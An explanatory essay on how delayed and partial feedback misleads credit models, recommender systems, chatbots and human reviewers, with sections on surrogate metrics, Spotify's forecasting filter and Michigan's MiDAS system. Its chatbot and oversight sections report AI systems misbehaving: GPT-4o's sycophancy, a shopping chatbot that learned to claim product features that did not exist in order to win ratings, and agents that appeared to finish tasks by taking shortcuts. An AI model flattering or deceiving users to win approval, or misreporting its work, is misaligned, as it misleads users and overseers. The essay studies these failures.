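
When debts are missing from credit files, a model can predict the right number of defaults but fail to identify the customers most at risk. Suppose 90% of a card company's customers have no hidden debts and default at a rate of 4%, while 10% have several and default at a rate of 14%. The two groups' credit files look the same, so the model gives everyone a 5% chance of default. That matches the overall rate (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%), but it is too low for customers with hidden debts and slightly too high for the rest.

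If the share with hidden debts rises to 30%, the default rate rises to 7%. The company still receives its own customers' outcomes as usual, so it will see the increase once the performance window closes and can detect that the model is wrong. But it can't tell from its records whether the cause is hidden debt, higher rents or something else.

Buy-now-pay-later loans are a common source of such debts. They let shoppers split a purchase into instalments, often four, and usually charge no interest if the customer pays on time. Someone can owe money to several providers without any of them seeing the other loans. Axios, in *FICO to incorporate buy-now-pay-later loans into credit scores* (2025), reported that over 90 million Americans were expected to use these loans that year.

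The credit bureaus began collecting data on buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans in 2022 (National Mortgage News, *FICO adds BNPL data to credit-scoring models*), but FICO's scores continued to leave them out. In April 2025 Affirm, one of the largest providers, began voluntarily reporting its four-instalment loans to the credit bureau Experian. In June FICO (2025) announced two versions of its existing Score 10 that take BNPL loans into account.

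Fortune (2025) noted that the new scores are optional for lenders and that not every provider shares its data, so a lender that adopts them will still miss some loans. FICO tested the effect by comparing Affirm customers who had at least one buy now, pay later loan with people who had none, and by simulating how the loans would change their scores. Customers of other providers may behave differently, so the test is limited evidence about the whole market.

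Payment experts quoted in Digital Transactions' *It Could Be Years Before BNPL Data Have Any Real Impact* expected slow adoption to limit the new scores' usefulness at first. It is unclear how many lenders had switched by late 2026. FICO's undated *Modernizing Credit Scoring for the BNPL Era* says that reporting is spreading gradually and that overlapping loans will remain hard to see until providers report more consistently.

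## What does a recommendation system miss when it learns from clicks?

A website that recommends podcasts gets feedback within seconds, but only in the form of clicks, whereas a lender waits a year or more for an outcome it can define exactly.

Suppose an app recommends two new podcasts to 1,000 people each. Eighty click on the first and 50 on the second, but two months later 8 still listen to the first and 20 to the second. A system trained on clicks will favour the first podcast by the end of the day. Training on lasting listeners would lead the system to favour the second, but it would have to wait two months for that data, and by then neither podcast would be new.

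Some outcomes never reach the log. If a listener follows bad medical advice from a show, the app records only that they listened. If someone cancels a subscription, the app records the cancellation, but the record doesn't show which of several hundred recommendations contributed to it. At Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give this difficulty in tracing causes as one reason why it is hard to train a system directly on whether users return.

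### When an early signal can replace a later outcome

Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier. Counting heart attacks in a trial of a heart drug takes years, so researchers would rather measure cholesterol. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitute, called a surrogate, is legitimate. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) restates his idea that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. This holds if, once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the outcome.

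Prentice's condition used the surrogate alone. Later versions, including one by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, also take account of what researchers knew about each person beforehand, as *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) explains. In terms of averages, the condition is

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X],

where T is the treatment (such as a new recommendation method), S is the early signal, X is what the website already knew about the user, and Y is the later outcome.

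Athey and colleagues use the condition to build a "surrogate index". An analyst takes old records in which both S and Y are known and fits a model that predicts Y from S and X. The analyst then applies it to everyone in a new experiment and compares the two groups' average predictions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this method: the two groups must not differ in hidden ways, the surrogacy condition must hold, and the relation between early signals and later outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the old records.

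A misleading cover image can break the surrogacy condition. Suppose 30% of the people who click on a show are still listening two months later, as are 5% of the people who don't click, having found the show some other way. The app replaces an honest cover image with a sensational one, and the click rate rises from 10% to 15%. The index predicts that the share of lasting listeners will rise from 7.5% to 8.75%. But the show disappoints many of the people who click, and only 18% of all who click stay, so the true share falls to about 7%. Even among people who clicked, the image they saw helps predict whether they stayed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this kind of reversal, in which engagement rises while retention falls, as the "surrogate paradox".

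The condition can also fail when the whole effect of the treatment passes through the early signal. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example, adapted here to podcasts. Suppose the number of episodes a user plays in the first week equals her prior interest, plus one if the app puts the show at the top of the page. The number she plays later equals her first-week number plus her prior interest. Moving the show to the top then adds one later episode. In the old records, however, users who played one more episode in the first week played two more later, because they were also more interested to begin with. The index would therefore predict twice the true gain.

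Chen also tested the index on data from an experiment in which a retailer sent marketing emails to some of 64,000 customers. The estimated effect on purchases was off by 24.9%. The method's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time, contained it 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for this problem detected it in only 11% of random splits, though it did detect a similar problem in an advertising experiment with almost 14 million users. A company with a smaller experiment could therefore easily miss an error large enough to matter.

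Chen prefers to correct the predictions with the real outcomes that have already arrived. If the predictions overstate the effect among customers whose purchases are known, the analyst can lower the estimate for everyone. This works only if those customers are a random sample, but they are usually the ones who joined the experiment first, and they may differ from people who joined later.

### How Spotify forecasts 60 days of listening

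Spotify once ranked podcasts by the chance that a user would "discover" them, which meant playing part of an episode of a show for the first time. It later adopted a longer-term score, which Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe as

score = chance of a discovery × expected active days after a discovery.

An active day is any day the user listens to the show during the 60 days that begin with the discovery. A show with an 8% chance of discovery and 5 expected active days scores 0.4, while one with a 5% chance and 12 expected days scores 0.6 and ranks higher.

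The longer measure created a delay. To estimate active days for a show, the model used only discoveries that were at least 60 days old. Newly released shows had no discoveries that old, so the model gave them all the same default value.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the default with a forecast that is updated daily. Their method, a Bayesian filter, first estimates from older shows how much people usually listen on each of the 60 days and how early listening relates to later listening. These estimates provide the starting forecast for a new show. Each day, the filter compares actual listening with the forecast and adjusts the forecast for the remaining days. If listeners return twice as often as usual in the first ten days, the forecast rises. It rises more with 5,000 listeners than with 50, because a high return rate in a small group could more easily be due to chance.

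The researchers trained the filter on 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested it on 200 released in early 2022. Its forecasts were fairly accurate after only ten days of listening. The researchers then used these listening histories to simulate four recommendation algorithms. One learned only from whether a user came back the day after discovering a show. Another waited for the full 60 days, a third used the filter, and a fourth saw all 60 days immediately, which is impossible in practice but gives the best available result for comparison.

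Regret is the shortfall from always recommending the best show. For the algorithm that relied on next-day data, regret kept growing at about the same rate, because those data poorly predicted two months of listening. The algorithm that waited did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The algorithm with the filter did only slightly worse than the one that received all the data immediately.

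In a second simulation, 60 shows were available at any time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. Waiting for a show's results now did no better than using the next-day proxy, because the show left the list at about the time they came in. The filter had less than half the regret of either. But in the original simulation, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows. Its advantage therefore depends on new shows behaving like old ones, which is similar to the third assumption behind the surrogate index.

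Spotify then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the system. The test lasted two months, involved hundreds of millions of users and changed the order of podcasts on one shelf of the home page. Both versions used the 60-day score, so the test compared the filter with waiting, not with a system trained on clicks.

| Change per recommendation seen | Newly released shows | All shows |
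|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Users saw almost the same number of recommendations in both versions, so the filter changed which shows they saw, not how many. For new shows, active days rose 50% and discoveries rose 30%, so the average discovery led to about 15% more listening days (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15). Across all shows, people tried slightly fewer podcasts but stayed with them longer. A team that judged the test by discoveries alone would have concluded that the new version was slightly worse.

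These are large effects for a system of this size, but they concern listening that followed directly from one shelf, and Spotify's own researchers measured them. The system also still aims for engagement. Someone who listens to an alarming show for 40 days and sleeps badly counts as a greater success than someone who learns what they wanted to know in two episodes. The filter shortens the wait for the 60-day measure, but it doesn't show whether the listener benefited.

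### What Pinterest and Netflix use as early signals

Pinterest looked for early signals by studying users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict which users would do this, based on their activity on a single day between the two periods.

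People who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regular users, but people also click more on days when they see more images. When the researchers divided each person's clicks by the number of images seen and compared the result with that person's recent average, more clicking went with a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Saving an image predicted later activity under both calculations, as did looking closely at images from several categories. The model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70, so even the best signals together had limited power to predict who would become a regular user.

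A signal that Pinterest adopted shows how a proxy can work on average but fail for some users. Opening an image and leaving it almost at once suggests disappointment, so the company trained its ranking system to avoid images that people would leave within a second. Overall results on the home page improved, but over a longer period retention fell among less active users. The researchers found that for these users a visit of more than half a second could signal interest. With a half-second limit for them and a one-second limit for regular users, activity trends were positive for both groups, and the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search, rose by 0.16%.

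Netflix also relies on learned proxies. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenRec* that the true long-term measures are "noisy and delayed", so separate models estimate how strongly a given kind of viewing is associated with later behaviour, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Netflix then gives more weight to examples of viewing with a high estimated value when it trains its new ranking system, which is based on a large language model. In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, the company's main measure rose by 0.006%. The test compared the entire new system with the old one, so it doesn't show what the proxies contributed.

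The three companies' percentages are not comparable, because Spotify's cover one shelf, Pinterest's cover sessions on its service, and Netflix doesn't define its main measure. All three companies have moved their target from a click to a return visit or a longer period of use. This makes the feedback a better guide to users' habits, but it still doesn't show whether users are glad of those habits.

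### Asking users what they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 and collected two sets of ten tweets for each. One set contained the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had placed at the top of the user's page, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

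Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. A company that measured only time spent would therefore have judged the feed a success, even though users said they did not want the political tweets it showed them.

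The researchers also used the answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each user valued most out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by users' stated wishes thus produces a less angry feed than ranking by engagement, but it may also produce a more one-sided feed, at least with so few tweets to choose from. A platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome.

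The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but not about lasting satisfaction, because participants answered right after reading each tweet. Their answers were a more direct measure of preference than clicks, but came no later. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had volunteered to install a browser extension.

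### No reaction to what nobody saw

All the feedback described so far concerns items that somebody saw. A recommendation system usually gets no reaction to an item it did not show, like a lender that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Retraining can turn a chance result into a lasting gap. An app shows a user 20 jazz podcasts and 20 history podcasts, and she would click on 10% of either kind. By luck she clicks on three of the jazz podcasts and one of the history podcasts, so the app estimates her interest at 15% and 5%. If it always recommends the kind with the higher estimate, it will show her only jazz. Her later clicks soon correct the jazz estimate, but the history estimate stays at 5% because she is never shown another history podcast.

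Zhang and colleagues' mathematics separates this problem from delay. Leaving out a small rounding term, they prove that the expected regret per user on a given day is at most

e^(−V) × σ × √(2K ln K / (c + n)).

K is the number of shows, and n is the number of earlier recommendations whose 60 days are complete. σ is how much results vary between users, and c depends on how much that variation exceeds the variation between shows. V measures how much information the incomplete listening histories provide about the final results. If early listening provides none, V is 0 and the app gains nothing by using it.

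The filter lowers the limit through V but doesn't change the K in front of the logarithm, which is there because each user reacts to only one show. If the app could observe every user's reaction to every show, that K would be 1. With 200 shows, the limit would then be about 14 times lower (√200).

The formula describes an algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain shows. The version Spotify tested on real users did not deliberately do this, because the teams running the test had other priorities. It did learn from discoveries anywhere in the app, including shows users found by searching, so it had some information about podcasts it had not recommended. But people who search for a show are probably keener on it than people who come across it on a shelf.

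Researchers disagree about how this kind of loop affects a whole population of users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users with known tastes and recommendation systems that learned from choices the systems had already influenced. The users' behaviour became more alike than their tastes justified, without making them better off.

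*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment comparing Spotify users who received personal podcast recommendations with users who received the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They reduced the variety that each person heard by about 12%, but increased the variety across users by about 6%, meaning that different people's listening became less alike.

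The simulation and the experiment disagree partly because they used different baselines. The simulation's baseline was an ideal system that knew users' tastes, while the experiment's was a list of popular podcasts, which itself pushes everyone in a group toward the same shows. The experiment supports the fear that personalisation narrows what an individual hears. Because it did not isolate the effect of retraining a system on its own recommendations, it leaves open whether repeated retraining makes people more alike over the years.

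Pinterest tries to counter the narrowing by giving double weight in training to images that a user engaged with outside their known interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%. The extra weight helps with interests the system has already detected by chance, but it can't apply to images that nobody saw. Showing some items at random would provide the missing reactions, but some of those recommendations would be poor.

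### Do "not interested" buttons work?

A "not interested" button lets users report errors that don't show up in clicks. It can correct the system only if users know about it and use it, and the system then responds.

The best-known test of YouTube's feedback buttons, now mainly of historical interest, is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none, depending on which group Mozilla had assigned them to. Compared with no feedback, "not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations and "don't recommend channel" about 43%.

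A later test, reported by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), used automated accounts instead of volunteers and reached a much more favourable result. Each account watched many videos on one topic until YouTube's home page filled with similar ones, then tried a single way of getting rid of them. Pressing "not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the similar videos from the home page, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

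The two figures measure different things. When an automated account with one artificial interest rejects that topic, it is easy for YouTube to identify which videos to stop recommending. A person who rejects one video about dieting may still watch others about cooking and exercise, so it is harder to tell which other videos they don't want. The later study shows that the button can work, while Mozilla's is closer to what people experienced in 2022. Neither study can establish how well YouTube's controls work in late 2026.

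Even a button that works perfectly gives filtered feedback. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% did not know that the "not interested" button existed. A company that counted presses would learn most from users who knew about the button and cared enough to press it. It would also miss people who enjoyed a video that misled them.

### Chatbots trained on immediate approval

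Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people judge an answer as soon as they read it, their approval is a proxy, like a click.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

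OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable measurements. It had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. Since the training signal and the A/B test both depended on what users liked in the moment, the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too eager to please them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but not established.

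*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism directly with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it, and only the chatbot has access to the specifications. If it falsely says that one of them has 8K, the customer will be pleased until the television arrives, rather than disappointed immediately by an honest answer.

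Researchers trained one version of a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' choices fell. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

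The researchers then tried both versions on 200 people, who chose products in invented shopping scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. (People who bought nothing received no further information.)

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
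| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. An A/B test using only these ratings would have shown no meaningful difference between the chatbots, even though most people came to regret the advice of one and most were content with the advice of the other.

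The hidden outcome in the experiment was unusually easy to reveal because each scenario had one clear requirement, and participants learned within minutes whether the product met it. People may wait years to learn whether advice about a career or an illness was right, and they may never know what would have happened if they had received different advice.

Simulated results are also a substitute for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results can help even when they are inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't influence them, so the chatbot has no incentive to raise false hopes. But this doesn't supply facts that the simulation lacks. If a laptop's hinge tends to break after a year and the simulation contains no information about hinges, raters will approve of the recommendation, and only buyers will discover the defect.

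## Can human overseers learn from late and partial outcomes?

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, shoppers rated a misleading chatbot as highly as a more honest one until they learned whether the product met their requirement. A loan officer or benefits caseworker who checks a system's decisions faces the same difficulty, because she must judge each decision before its outcome is known. Organisations employ such reviewers, and European law will require them for high-risk systems, in the hope that an experienced person will notice errors that don't show up in the data. This depends on whether the reviewer has learned from experience what an error looks like.

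### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied the good ones of firefighters and nurses. The first condition is that the work contains regular patterns, so that some cues reliably point to what will happen next. The second is that the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

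Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An infected baby soon shows obvious symptoms, so the nurse finds out whether she was right.

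A loan officer meets neither condition well. Kahneman and Klein say the cues for predicting default are weak because few borrowers default. The officer also waits a year or more for the result. If she approves 25 loans a month and 5% default, she will see about 15 defaults a year, each long after she met the applicant. If a tenth of her borrowers are seasonal workers with a default rate of 8%, she will see two or three defaults among them each year, instead of the one or two expected at 5%. Nobody could notice that difference from memory, and the lender in the earlier example needed 1,000 such loans to be sure of it.

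Statistical methods are better suited than human judgement to weak patterns because they can detect such patterns in large samples and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared statistical methods with professional judgement. The statistical methods did better in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein therefore favour algorithms for approving personal loans, but want people to supervise the algorithms and watch for changing conditions. They acknowledge that this is difficult because people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

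A reviewer can still help by noticing what the system does not record. An officer may notice that a payslip comes from an employer that closed last year, and she can check this by phone the same day. But skill at one part of a job does not guarantee skill at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An officer who is often right about payslips may become just as confident about predicting defaults, which she has had far less opportunity to learn.

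### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt and plentiful feedback. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before other signs appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so his experience gave him no reason to doubt his method.

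The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this case to introduce the idea of a "wicked" learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and a person can connect each outcome to the judgement that led to it. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind if the cases a person learns from match those she later has to judge, apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ systematically.

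In their example, a manager hires only people who score above 10 on a test, so she never sees how the others would have performed. If those she hires get excellent mentors, they will do better than their ability alone would explain. If the local university lowers its admission standards, her past experience may no longer fit the new applicants. She faces the same problems of selective labels, intervention and drift that affect a lender's model, and more years in the job may not correct them.

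### Confidence without the missing cases

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in 1978 that the feedback people receive can keep them confident in poor judgement. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and a reviewer with no skill approves 600 of the 1,000 at random. About 540 of those approved would repay, so the reviewer would see a success rate of about 90%.

| Reviewer's decision | Would repay | Would default | Does she see the outcome? |
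|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 540 | 60 | Yes |
| Refuse | 360 | 40 | No |

She sees 540 successes and 60 failures, so 90% of her approvals look right. Counting her refusals too, she made the right decision in only 580 of the 1,000 cases. Her record looks good because most applicants would repay, whoever approved them. A skilled reviewer who approved 600 applicants might see only 20 default, a success rate of 97%. Without someone to compare herself with, the unskilled reviewer has no reason to think that 90% is poor.

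An overseer of loan decisions can become too cautious because she learns about her false approvals but not her false refusals. If a few borrowers default after she reverses the system's refusals, she may stop reversing them and never see the repaid loans that would have changed her mind. Hogarth and colleagues include this pattern, the "hot stove" effect, among their examples.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) cites direct evidence that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

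Telling reviewers the outcomes might help, but how they receive them seems to matter. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure about each candidate he met. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched simulated outcomes arrive one after another, then gave fairly accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. Those outcomes were complete and immediate, which a lender's can't be, so a quarterly list of defaults might do little to improve a loan officer's judgement. Neither case tests this directly, though, and the first is one man's recollection.

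### Controlling a system whose effects come late

Some overseers adjust the whole system, as a credit committee does when it changes the approval cutoff. The experiments closest to this task use the Beer Distribution Game, in which players run the stages of a supply chain, from retailer to factory. Each player orders stock from the next stage up and receives it after a delay, and players try to keep total costs low. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that orders and stocks swung widely and that players' decisions were systematically worse than the best available ones.

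The players over-ordered because they failed to allow for goods they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Suppose a shop manager sells 10 cases a week, has 60 in stock and wants 100, and deliveries take four weeks. If she orders the missing 40 cases on top of the usual 10 every week until the first large delivery arrives, she will have ordered 160 extra cases to fill a gap of 40, and her stock will climb to 220. She will then stop ordering, start again too late and run low.

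A credit committee could make the same mistake. Suppose defaults have reached 6%, the target is 4%, and the committee tightens its terms enough to bring new loans back to 4%. With a twelve-month performance window, the next three quarterly reports will still show 6%, because they cover loans made before the change. If the committee reacted to each report, it would tighten its terms four times before it saw the effect of the first change. By then it would be refusing many people who would have repaid, and it would have no repayment data on them to reveal the error.

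Most of Sterman's players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. He suggests that this belief hinders learning because people look for the fault in the wrong place. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual operational causes of the swings. Despite this information, orders still varied more at each stage further from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

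However, Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that players' performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice, contrary to earlier findings. A player can start a new game immediately, but a committee that changes its terms once a year and waits twelve months for the result gets only about ten attempts in a decade, each under different economic conditions.

The game combines delay with several players who affect one another, so these results don't show how much harm each extra week of waiting does. In other experiments with simulated businesses and economies, people also generally made poor decisions, especially when the effects of those decisions were delayed or indirect. They sometimes did worse than simple rules would have.

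The findings apply more directly to people who adjust a model than to caseworkers. A committee's past decisions about a model determine the figures it sees later, much as a player's orders determine her later stock, whereas approving one applicant rarely affects the next. The game is also easier than casework in one respect, because every delivery eventually arrives, while caseworkers never see how a refused applicant would have turned out. A real committee may do better than the players did, because its analysts can remind it which loans predate the last change.

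### What reviewers of automated systems miss

Recent work gives reasons to doubt that a reviewer will catch a system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The experimenters could count these errors because they knew the right answers, but in a clinic a missed cancer might not be discovered for months or years.

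In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite other studies in which overseers overlooked inaccurate outputs or introduced their own errors and biases. They distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs, such as a radiologist editing a report, from the person who watches results across many cases and can have the system retrained. A loan officer who corrects one file at a time can't find a systematic error, because it is visible only across many files.

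Improving the system can make the reviewer's job harder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that people can become complacent with a highly reliable agent and find its failures harder to notice.

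When an agent rarely fails, its reviewers get little practice at recognising errors and little evidence about their own accuracy. A reviewer who checks 20 tasks a day will see two errors a day if the agent fails one time in ten. If it fails one time in a thousand, she will see about one every ten weeks, and she may never find out if she misses it.

The laboratory's researchers were better placed to find failures than most users are, because they set repeatable tasks with agreed criteria and examined the agents' logs and outputs afterwards. Their observations show how failures can escape notice, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

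Reviewers who lack outcome data tend to rely on signs that are available immediately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers likewise assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These proxies can make a reviewer confident in a wrong answer.

### When a hurried approval counts as a success

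Developers may use records of a reviewer's approvals to judge or train the system. Many AI agents ask for permission before taking an important step. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who receive many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. Attentive reviewers reject 80 of the wrong ones and approve everything else, so the approval rate is 92%. Tired reviewers reject only 20, and the rate rises to 98%. A developer who treats approval as success will conclude that the agent has improved, although it has not changed. The records now contain 80 wrong actions labelled as successes, up from 20.

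Training on those records could make the next version worse. If reviewers are more likely to approve a short, confident summary than a plan that spells out the risks, training will favour the summary. Reviewers will then have less to question, and their approvals will become even weaker evidence of quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train a system to win approval that no longer depends on careful checking.

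Mitchell and colleagues argue for this loop but do not measure it. The radiologist experiment and Liang and colleagues' work on chatbots trained on immediate ratings each support part of it, but neither shows how tired human reviewers would affect a working agent.

Lenders could make a similar mistake without any AI agent. If loan officers confirm 98% of a model's refusals, a manager might report that the model is 98% accurate. But the officers may have agreed because the refusals were right, or because they had only two minutes for each file. If the lender then labels the confirmed refusals as bad loans and retrains the model on them, it treats the model's own predictions as outcomes.

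Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the cases and recording how many reviewers catch, to find out whether they are paying attention. They also suggest asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the system's, and checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to assess staff. Planted errors would give reviewers the quick, clear feedback that real outcomes rarely provide, but an organisation can plant only kinds of error it already knows about. A loan officer could catch every forged payslip in such a test and still approve mispriced loans to seasonal workers.

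## Do complaints and appeals reveal the errors that the data miss?

A caseworker may never learn whether a benefits decision was right, but the person it concerns often knows at once. Someone accused of claiming unemployment benefit while she had a job knows which weeks she worked. Her complaint can reach the agency long before any outcome statistics do. A complaint can also reveal that someone was wrongly refused, an error that never appears in a lender's repayment records.

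But complaints are filtered too. A complaint reveals an error only if the person notices the decision, suspects that it is wrong, knows how to object and thinks it worth the effort, and if someone then believes her. Suppose 80% of wrongly treated people notice the decision in time, half of those suspect an error, half of those know how to object, and a quarter of those go through with it. Then only 5% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) will appeal.

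### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

Suppose an agency makes 40,000 adverse decisions a year and 10% are wrong. Of the people it treated wrongly, 5% appeal. Of the people it treated correctly, 1% also appeal, because they mistakenly think the decision was wrong or hope to win anyway. All the valid appeals succeed, and the rest fail.

| Original decision | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals |
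|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 36,000 | 360 | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 560 | 200 |

The error rate is 10%, but the agency might quote the share of all decisions that are reversed, which is 0.5%, while its critics might quote the share of appeals that end in reversal, which is 36%.

Both figures can also change while the decisions stay the same. If clearer letters from the agency led 20% of wrongly treated people to appeal, there would be 800 reversals. These would be 2% of decisions and 69% of appeals, so the agency would seem to have become much worse.

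In general, if e is the error rate, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal and b the share of everyone else who does, then

share of appeals that succeed = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

This equals e only when a and b are the same. An agency that knew wrongly treated people were five times as likely as others to appeal could work back from 36% to 10%. But to know that, it would have to find out how many of the people who did not appeal had been wrongly treated.

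### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan eventually discovered errors in the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013 to handle claims and detect fraud. According to Government Technology, the system judged cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some dating back to 2007.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. The system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that any mistake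 was unintentional. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the state demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from the claimant's tax refunds and wages.

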